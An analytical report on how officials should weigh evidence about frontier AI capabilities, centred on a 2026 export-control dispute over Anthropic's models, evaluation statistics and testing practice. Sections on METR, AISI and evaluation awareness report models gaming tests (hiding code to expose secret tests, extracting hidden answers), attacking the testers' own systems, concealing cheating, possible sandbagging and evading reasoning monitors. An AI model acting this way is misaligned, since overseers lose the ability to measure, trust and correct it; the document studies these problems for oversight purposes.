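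That account, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), followed two weeks of review with the government and Amazon. Anthropic reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested on the exploit code could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported behaviour in over 99% of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often. It says that researchers from CAISI, the federal testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

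On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### Who vouches for what

| Statement | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The government restricted both models on 12 June and lifted the controls on 30 June | Both sides |
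| Amazon's findings prompted the order | Both sides; Amazon will not discuss it |
| The report showed only routine defensive work | Anthropic, and an outside expert who read a copy that Anthropic gave her; officials claim far more |
| Weaker models found the same flaws and produced the same exploit code | Anthropic alone |
| The new classifier blocks the reported behaviour over 99% of the time | Anthropic alone |
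| CAISI tested the safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong | Anthropic alone |
| Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | Officials; a source close to Anthropic denies it |

Anthropic's case depends mostly on the comparison with weaker models, and the company had a lot of money at stake in the result. Its post lists the models that succeeded but omits how many attempts each one had and whether the testers pointed them towards the right piece of code. Confirming a flaw in a marked passage is much easier than searching a whole program for one. Five of the eight models in the exploit test were Anthropic's own.

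There is some outside support. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, the expert who read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also called it odd that the abilities in the report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. More than 100 security specialists wrote to the government that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". None of this is an independent rerun of the comparison, which would be the most useful evidence.

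The lifting of the controls doesn't settle the matter either. The Commerce Department stopped requiring a licence once Anthropic had promised several security measures, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but didn't say what the analysis found. Anthropic describes CAISI's work as a test of safeguards. A good result means that users will struggle to get past the safeguards, but it doesn't show what the model can do that other models can't.

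The government's position is more reasonable than its critics allow. Anthropic had itself said that the underlying model was powerful, so officials didn't need Amazon to tell them. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, any gap in the safeguards is alarming. Officials may also have had other evidence. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had announced its own progress against Fable 5's safeguards on 9 June, but it was unclear whether this influenced the order. Unnamed sources also said that a group linked to China was suspected of using Amazon's method, but Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, found no public evidence for this.

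Still, a gap in the safeguards matters most if it gives users something weaker models don't already offer. An official can check this by giving the same task to a model already on sale. Anthropic claimed to have done so by Friday evening, so the check should be quick enough even for an official who has reasons to act before the evidence is complete. Herrera and Nolan report that the company made this argument that day but didn't persuade the administration.

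The government did not publish the order, the reason for it or its legal basis, so the public could not judge the government's reasoning. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested that the Commerce Department explain the nature of the threat, what would remove it, and how likely other models were to pose the same threat. Explaining the last point would have required comparing the model with others.

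### How far a result should change an official's mind

Suppose an official wants to know whether a new model is advanced, meaning that it gives users something existing tools don't, or ordinary, meaning that it doesn't. Before seeing any evidence, she puts the chance that it is advanced at 20%. Then she sees a striking demonstration that an advanced model would have a 95% chance of producing and an ordinary one a 90% chance.

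The table uses a hypothetical group of 1,000 such models, of which 200 are advanced. It compares the demonstration with a harder test, which an advanced model passes with probability 0.80 and an ordinary one with probability 0.05.

| | Striking demonstration | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among 200 advanced models | 190 | 160 |
| Successes among 800 ordinary models | 720 | 40 |
| Share of successes from advanced models | 190 of 910, or 21% | 160 of 200, or 80% |

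The official should raise her estimate from 20% to about 21% after the demonstration, and to 80% after a pass on the harder test.

The *likelihood ratio* summarises the difference. It is the probability of the result if the model is advanced, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is ordinary:

Odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which hardly changes the odds. The harder test has a ratio of 0.80 / 0.05, or 16, which raises the odds to 4 to 1.

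The harder test misses one in five advanced models, more than the easier test does, but passing it is more informative because ordinary models almost never do. How impressive a result looks depends mostly on how hard the task is for people, which can be a poor guide to how hard it is for last year's models.

If Anthropic's tests of the exploit code are right, ordinary models produce it nearly every time, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and Amazon's report barely changes the odds that Mythos 5 is advanced. The report would not be evidence that Mythos 5 is ordinary either, so an official who already had good reasons to think it advanced should go on thinking so. If the officials who spoke to Fox Business are right, and the testers reached abilities that no other model has, the ratio is very large. The two sides disagree about how likely an ordinary model is to produce the same result,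 and a comparison test would estimate that probability.

Adding more weak demonstrations helps less than it seems. Ten independent demonstrations, each with a ratio of 1.06, would raise the official's estimate from 20% to about 30%. If ten people pass on the same finding, their reports count as one demonstration. At least six companies called the administration about Fable 5, but Anthropic's understanding was that the government had received only one finding. An official who gets six worried calls should ask each caller what they saw firsthand.

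The exact wording of a result matters too. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a committee that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and he attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency. News coverage repeated the claim of break-ins, for instance in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems*. An official later said, in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during an authorised exercise, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. Breaking into most of a country's classified systems within hours would have an enormous likelihood ratio, but finding vulnerabilities has a fairly low one unless the flaws were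 hard to find, because ordinary scanners also find them.

### Scoring the gain over existing tools

After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading how serious a failure of a model's safeguards is. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- *Capability gain* is how far the failure takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, such as scanners, public collections of attack code and other released models.
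- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same method works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with AI systems it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn the method.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding goes in the lowest level. The draft also lowers the gain when a method produces many false alarms, because the attacker then has to supply the expertise that the model was meant to replace.

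Anthropic illustrates the criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In two versions of the example, somebody gets past a model's safeguards in December 2021 and the model finds the flaw when no other tool can, so the gain is large. In a third version, a present-day model finds the same flaw, but the gain is zero because every scanner now detects it. The model does the same thing in all three versions, so the difference in gain comes only from the change in baseline.

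This is the right question to ask, but the draft has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic wrote it just after losing its main product for over two weeks, and the company's own test results would put Amazon's finding at or near zero. Whoever chooses the comparison models largely decides the score, so the developer whose model is under review shouldn't choose them. Second, the baseline rises whenever a rival releases a stronger model, so an ability's score can fall without the ability becoming less dangerous, as with the EU's relative threshold. A low score means that restricting this one model would achieve little, even though the ability may still be dangerous.

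### The missing denominator

In the arithmetic so far, we have assumed that the official sees the result of a single attempt. Usually she sees a success without knowing how many attempts came before it.

Even a system that solves a task only 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. A developer can therefore probably get a successful demonstration from a weak system by running it many times.

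This has a large effect on the likelihood ratio. Compare that system with a much better one that succeeds 20% of the time:

| What the official learns | Probability at a 20% success rate | Probability at a 2% success rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, and it succeeded | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 |
| At least one success in 50 attempts | over 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| Exactly one success in 50 attempts | 0.0002 | 0.37 | 0.0005 |

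If a developer announced a single attempt in advance and it succeeded, a 20% belief in the better system would rise to 71%. If the developer picked the success from 50 attempts, the belief would rise only to 28%. If the developer also revealed that the other 49 attempts failed, the full record would be overwhelming evidence against the better system, which would have succeeded about ten times. An official who doesn't ask about the failures can't be sure whether the demonstration is evidence for or against the better system.

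This can happen without anyone being dishonest. If 1,000 people each try a model once on a different hard problem, and it succeeds 2% of the time, about 20 will have a true and exciting story to tell, and most of the other 980 will say nothing.

Mathematics has good examples, because many people have tried AI models on the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of these attempts, compiled by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, with success rates of only one to two percent. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that successes go viral while failures are rarely published. In another post reported by The Decoder, he noted that solutions tend to be simpler when the AI does more of the work. That is partly another selection effect, since automated systems can work through a long list of obscure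 problems and solve the easy ones.

### A sweep that published its failures

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran a mathematics system called Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that a public database then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, reported what happened at each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
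| Answers that the system's own checker passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct, and an answer to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Of those 13, already in the literature | 8 |
| Of those 13, apparently new | 5 |

This table could support several true headlines. Nearly a third of the answers that people could mark were correct. The system resolved 13 open problems, or 1.9% of those it tried, and produced something new on five, or 0.7%. Feng and colleagues published the whole table on Tao's advice. Even the lowest figure could be an underestimate, because the mathematicians didn't mark the 488 answers that the checker rejected, some of which may have been right.

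The largest drop among the correct answers, from 63 to 13, occurred because 50 of them answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask. Their reasoning wasn't faulty, but a misprint or an ambiguous definition had often made the problem trivial. Software benchmarks can go wrong in a similar way, because a program can satisfy the scoring rule without doing the job.

Checking whether the results were new took the most work. For five of the eight old results, Aletheia found a published solution. For the other three, it produced its own proofs, and people later found earlier published ones. The researchers read the system's logs to make sure it hadn't looked up the answers, but they couldn't rule out that it had learned them during training. They had once counted nine new results, but that number fell as they searched the literature and consulted outside experts. It may have fallen again, since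 Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* later reported four new solutions and nine old ones.

Two hobbyists' claim about Problem 333 stood for even less time. On Christmas morning 2025, one of them announced that an AI model had resolved the problem on its own, which he believed was a first. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper.

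An open problem may also be easier than it sounds. In this database, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Their experts thought that none of the five new results would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of a graduate student exercise. An official should be equally careful with a software flaw that "went unnoticed for twenty years", because skilled people may have searched for it all that time without finding it, or nobody may have looked.

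Regulators also need to know whether a reported cost is per problem tried or per problem solved. In May 2026 another DeepMind team resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems and reported a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for each problem tried, each problem solved cost about $12,000.

A single result can still be strong evidence when ordinary systems almost never produce anything like it. That same month OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's conjecture on the "unit distance" problem, a 1946 problem about distances between points on a plane. Tim Gowers, one of nine leading mathematicians who commented on the proof, wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to its standard. No weaker model was known to have disproved the conjecture in any number of attempts, so the result would be strong evidence even if the model had needed a thousand.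 But anyone who wanted to know how often the model could do such a thing, or at what price, would still need to know how many attempts it made.

### Five checks for any demonstration

The checks below are in rough order of cost for a software claim, cheapest first.

1. *Weaker models.* Give the same task to several older or free models, with the same instructions, tools and number of attempts. The person running them shouldn't know the answer, or hints will creep in. Record the weakest model that succeeds. Do this before the result is public if possible, because afterwards a model with web access may simply look it up.
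2. *Attempts.* Ask for a log of every run, including those the engineers made while they were getting the system to work, and for the total bill. If there is no log, treat the result as one success in an unknown number of attempts.
3. *Existing tools.* Find out what a free scanner, a search engine or a competent person achieves with the same time and money. A model can beat every older model and still do no better than a scanner.
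4. *Selection.* Ask who chose the task, and whether they chose it before or after seeing the result. The best remedy is for the regulator to pick fresh tasks of the same kind and count every outcome.
5. *Novelty.* Search for the answer in anything the model could have read, such as public lists of known flaws. Then ask a specialist whether the problem was difficult or merely neglected. This can take longer than all the other checks together, as it did for the Erdős problems.

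Even a demonstration that does badly on every check can establish a *lower bound* on a system's capability. If the system did something once, it can do at least that much under those conditions. Later failures don't change this, but the bound doesn't hold if the system found the answer ready-made or a person did the hard part.

Amazon's report showed that a skilled tester could get Fable 5, with its safeguards on, to find those flaws and exploit one of them. This is a lower bound on what the model can do under those conditions. If Anthropic's comparison is right, much weaker models can do the same, so the report would be a poor reason to restrict Fable 5 in particular. It would be an equally poor reason to clear Fable 5, because the model may also be able to do something much harder.

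## Measuring what the model can do at full strength

Amazon's report set a minimum for what Fable 5 can do. To find out how much more a model can do, somebody has to design a test, run it many times and count every result. Ideally, an official would have reason to worry if the model passes and reason to relax if it fails.

Making a failure informative is harder. In the earlier example, a pass on the harder test raised the official's estimate that the model was advanced from 20% to 80%. By the same arithmetic, a failure would lower it from 20% to 5%. Suppose the testers use poor tools and stop each run too early, so that only 30% of advanced models pass instead of 80%. A failure then lowers the estimate only to about 16%, because most advanced models also fail.

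### Lower and upper bounds

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions, other tools or more training, and nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have seen its best performance.

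The paper's main example is a hacking benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. A project called Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. An official who had cleared the model on the first result would have been badly wrong about what it could do.

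Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test proves an ability absent, but a conditional upper bound is often enough for an official, such as a finding that five specialists with four weeks and $50,000 of computing power could not get the model to do something. A less skilled attacker with less money probably couldn't either. Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this for misuse by people, provided that the testers are better than the attackers at getting results out of the model. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not hostile states. They are more pessimistic about a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no tester found.

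A conditional bound also goes out of date. Somebody may publish a better scaffold the following month, so a report that clears a model should state how hard the testers tried and when they tested it.

### Designing the test before running it

Testers should choose held-out tasks that closely resemble the activity of concern, because tasks from the same general field may not be close enough. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates how often its own agents completed real research tasks by themselves: 79% of the time for tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% for those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Both kinds of task are part of AI research, but a test made up of the first would badly overstate what the agents can do on the second.

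The next step is to settle the scoring rule, including which runs the testers will exclude and why. Automatic checks take little effort and are consistent, but they can miss what matters about a piece of work. METR, a research non-profit that tests how well AI agents handle long tasks, found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it scored it automatically.

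METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff separate preparation from measurement. They first try a model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. Then they run it on a separate, larger test set. Testers who adjust their prompts on the same tasks they score tend to get inflated results, because some of the adjustments help only with those tasks.

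METR runs each task six times. Repeats show how consistent a model is, but they can't make up for a shortage of tasks. On tasks that take skilled people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Running one of those tasks a thousand times could therefore give a success rate close to 100% or close to zero, depending on the task.

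Finally, the report should give the result of every run, including the failures and the excluded runs.

### How the computing budget changes the result

An agent uses tokens whenever it reasons or acts, and testers usually cap the total. A low cap works like a short time limit in an exam. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at AISI, the British testing institute, measured how much difference the cap makes. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks with unusually large token budgets. They let the models submit many answers and had them summarise their earlier work when a run became too long for the context window.

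| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
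| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain, since the researchers used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. Scores on the two software benchmarks hardly improved because their usual budgets are already large. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens did improve those scores by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

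More computing power seems to help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. Hacking allows such checks, so a test with a low token limit is especially likely to understate a model's hacking ability. Models solved about 8% of AISI's self-contained hacking tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a high token limit than older ones, so a low limit can hide much of the difference between them.

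Testers also have to decide how much feedback to give a model. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added about 9 points when the models got no feedback and 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right. The fair choice depends on the activity, because a hacker finds out at once whether an attack worked, while a novice following a laboratory protocol may not know for weeks.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. Success rates fell on most benchmarks when the models got no feedback and the researchers counted only the first or the last submission. Counting any correct submission measures what a model can produce, but a user who can't recognise the right answer would get results closer to the stricter count.

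To choose a token budget, testers can plot the success rate against the number of tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower bound. If it has levelled off, more tokens alone probably won't help much, though a better scaffold might. It makes sense to ask for the whole curve, because an official worried about hostile states needs the result at a very high budget, while the result at a low budget is more relevant to the threat from petty criminals.

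### Ten runs on a simulated network

AISI has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

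Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate. A *95% confidence interval* gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10, the exact interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare.

| Result in ten runs | Observed success rate | Exact 95% interval |
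|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April: 3 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Newer checkpoint, May: 6 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, May: 3 | 30% | 7% to 65% |

So these results don't establish that Mythos Preview's success rate doubled in a month. If an unchanged model with a true success rate of about 45% did two sets of ten runs, the number of successes would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. A second simulated network, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement. The April version couldn't finish it, but the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 runs. An official who receives a test result should therefore ask which checkpoint the testers used and whether the developer has changed the model since.

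The April result also shows why it matters to choose the scoring rule in advance. Mythos Preview finished 30% of its runs but completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. Both figures are accurate, so a tester who chose between them afterwards could make the model look mediocre or formidable.

Now suppose that a model fails all ten runs. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

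*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a model fails a task ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at one-sided 95% confidence. Lowering this limit to 5% would take 59 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

Even 299 failures would only put an upper limit on the success rate under the test's conditions. More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they can't correct for weak elicitation. None of the models that AISI tried could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A laboratory that capped its runs at 10 million could have recorded only failures and reported, using sound statistics, that the success rate was below 1%. With 100 million tokens, the newer Mythos checkpoint succeeded more often than not.

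The simulation is also easier than a real attack. AISI gave the models an initial foothold in the network and told them to attack it. Nobody was defending the network, it had no defensive software, and models weren't penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but it can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It plans to add active defences to its tests, which RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends.

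A pass is less alarming than it sounds because the test network was undefended. If the elicitation was good, the lack of defences also makes a failure more reassuring, since a model that can't take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a defended one.

### Time horizons and the trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol

METR summarises a model's results as a *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the fitted curve has the form

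P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*b*)

where *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls. With a horizon of two hours and *b* = 1, a model would have an 80% chance on half-hour tasks and a 20% chance on eight-hour tasks.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its usual scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these runs:

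| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. The estimates differ so much because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 in its suite take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and the results on these tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. If the cheating runs count as successes, Sol passes so many of these tasks that the crossing point is far beyond 16 hours, the longest length at which METR considers its measurements reliable.

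METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure is a sensible default, since the model didn't do the task, but the model might have been able to do it without cheating. And if the official is worried about hacking, a model that breaks into its own test has shown a relevant skill. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this judgement on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

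Even without cheating, time horizons are less exact than they look, partly because they depend on the computing budget. When AISI raised the token cap on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the best models' 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14. In May, the longest task in the set took 12 hours, so the higher figure is probably an extrapolation.

Estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in them might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. Horizons are therefore better for tracking progress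 than for deciding whether a model has passed a fixed threshold.

Tenfold increases in time horizon are not all equally impressive. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

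Finally, a horizon applies only to tasks like those in the test. METR's tests mostly use self-contained software tasks with clear criteria for success. For tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. Real work can also be harder than the test tasks. OpenAI had models more capable than Sol by October, and Sol's lowest estimated horizon was over 11 hours. Yet OpenAI estimated that its agents that month completed only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

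METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

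### Reading the transcripts

Testers find cheating only if they look for it. METR looks for it in *transcripts*, the full records of its runs, which include every action the model took and any reasoning it wrote down. METR searches them with keywords and language models, and several people then review the suspicious ones.

Like Sol, every model that AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines that weren't part of the task. One model faced a hacking task that was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. It ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert.

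Asking a model what it did isn't enough to detect cheating. Models didn't reliably disclose cheating, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI combines an automated monitor with manual review. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results, but acknowledges that the monitor may miss some cases.

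Transcripts can also show that a failure was misleading, for example because the model refused the task, ran out of tokens or lost access to a tool. DeepSeek-R1's low score in the benchmark trial described earlier was misleading in this way. A tester who checks only successes will catch cheating but still underestimate what the model can do.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might deliberately do badly, which would be sandbagging by the model itself rather than by its developer. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that hides its hacking skills in a test, so that the developer takes too few precautions.

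There is good evidence of test awareness. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI reporting more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model also did slightly worse on some biological tests, and thezvi worries about sandbagging, though more in general than because of these scores.

None of this shows that Astra underperformed on purpose. A model can recognise a test and still try its best, and a slight fall in scores could easily be chance. Stronger evidence would come from giving the model equally difficult tasks, some of which look like tests and some like ordinary work. If it did much worse on the ones that look like tests, an official would have reason to distrust its failures on tests. A pass would still be evidence of ability, because a model can't fake a pass on a properly secured test.

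Another check is to train the model briefly on the task. If its performance jumps after a few examples, the model probably had most of the ability already. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this only works where people can supply examples, so it won't uncover a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

Reading the model's reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, at least in some tests. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

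### What deeper access lets testers check

An outsider with an ordinary account cannot run some of these checks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several levels of access and explains how each affects a test's *false negatives*, where testers miss a dangerous ability, and *false positives*, where they overestimate one.

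| Access | What testers can do | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Released product only | Use the model as a customer would | Safeguards can hide abilities, and usage limits may prevent enough runs |
| Black-box, before release | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning or with its safeguards off | Fewer false negatives, because testers can tell a refusal from an inability |
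| Grey-box | Also see some of the model's internal calculations, such as how probable it considers each possible word | Less random variation in the results |
| White-box | See all the internal calculations and train the model further | Fewer false negatives, because testers can find abilities that prompts don't bring out |

Grey-box access can help testers find rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a short-answer question 2% of the time. A tester with black-box access who asks ten times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it. A tester with grey-box access, who can read the model's probabilities, could see the 2% directly. This is less helpful for a long hacking task, where success depends on thousands of decisions.

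For its test of Sol, METR had generous black-box access: the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning. This was enough to detect the cheating, but it would not have let METR train the model to find out whether it was holding back.

Testers also need information and time. If a developer shares its test results and methods, outsiders can look for gaps in them. With more time, they can also repeat surprising runs and fix broken tasks. Charnock and colleagues expect this to reduce both false positives and false negatives. They report that AISI and another testing group, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's standard procedure takes at least one to two weeks, so even experienced testers would have had to leave something out.

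Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving testers deep access. Testers could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks, for instance by letting testers use the model's internals through a controlled connection without getting a copy. They propose three levels of access, from black-box with minimal information to white-box with comprehensive information. They suggest the highest level for models with a step change in ability or when the decision to release depends on the results. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

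Security also affects how reassuring a good test result is. If testers had white-box access and still couldn't get a dangerous result, attackers who can only use the public product will probably fail too. But someone who steals the model's weights has the same access as the testers, and possibly more time. Barnett and Thiergart therefore argue that a safety case that relies on testers having better access than attackers also relies on the developer's ability to prevent theft.

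Even with deep access, testers may not be free to publish what they find. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and say where redactions mattered, but readers of the public version can't check most of the evidence behind those conclusions.

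## Separating the model from the software around it

Suppose testers follow all of this advice and find that a system solves 80% of held-out hacking tasks. The system is a model in a scaffold, and the 80% measures the two together. An official considering whether to restrict the model still doesn't know how much would change if people lost access to it.

The scaffold may be doing much of the work, because it is partly human expertise in the form of code. A scaffold for finding software flaws might contain a list of risky code patterns, a collection of inputs that tend to crash programs, and a routine that throws out false alarms. Somebody who knew the field chose each of these. Park and Yun (2026) built a system in which AI agents do *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program unusual inputs until it crashes. They write that designing the agents' tasks "requires domain expertise and iterative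 experimentation". The experts have finished by the time the test starts, so the run looks fully automatic. (People who work with the model during the task also contribute, but measuring that takes a different kind of experiment.)

### Ablation and the two-by-two comparison

*Ablation* means removing one component of a system and measuring how much performance falls. If a system's success rate drops from 80% to 60% without its list of risky patterns, the list adds 20 percentage points in that system, though it might add more or less in another. When two components find the same flaw, removing either one changes nothing, so an ablation that removes one component at a time can make both look useless.

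Most scaffolds do nothing without a model, so testers usually replace the model with a weaker one instead of removing it. They can also replace the full scaffold with a minimal one that only lets the model read files and run commands. That gives four combinations. The success rates here are invented:

| | Minimal scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 5% | 25% |
| Strong model | 30% | 80% |

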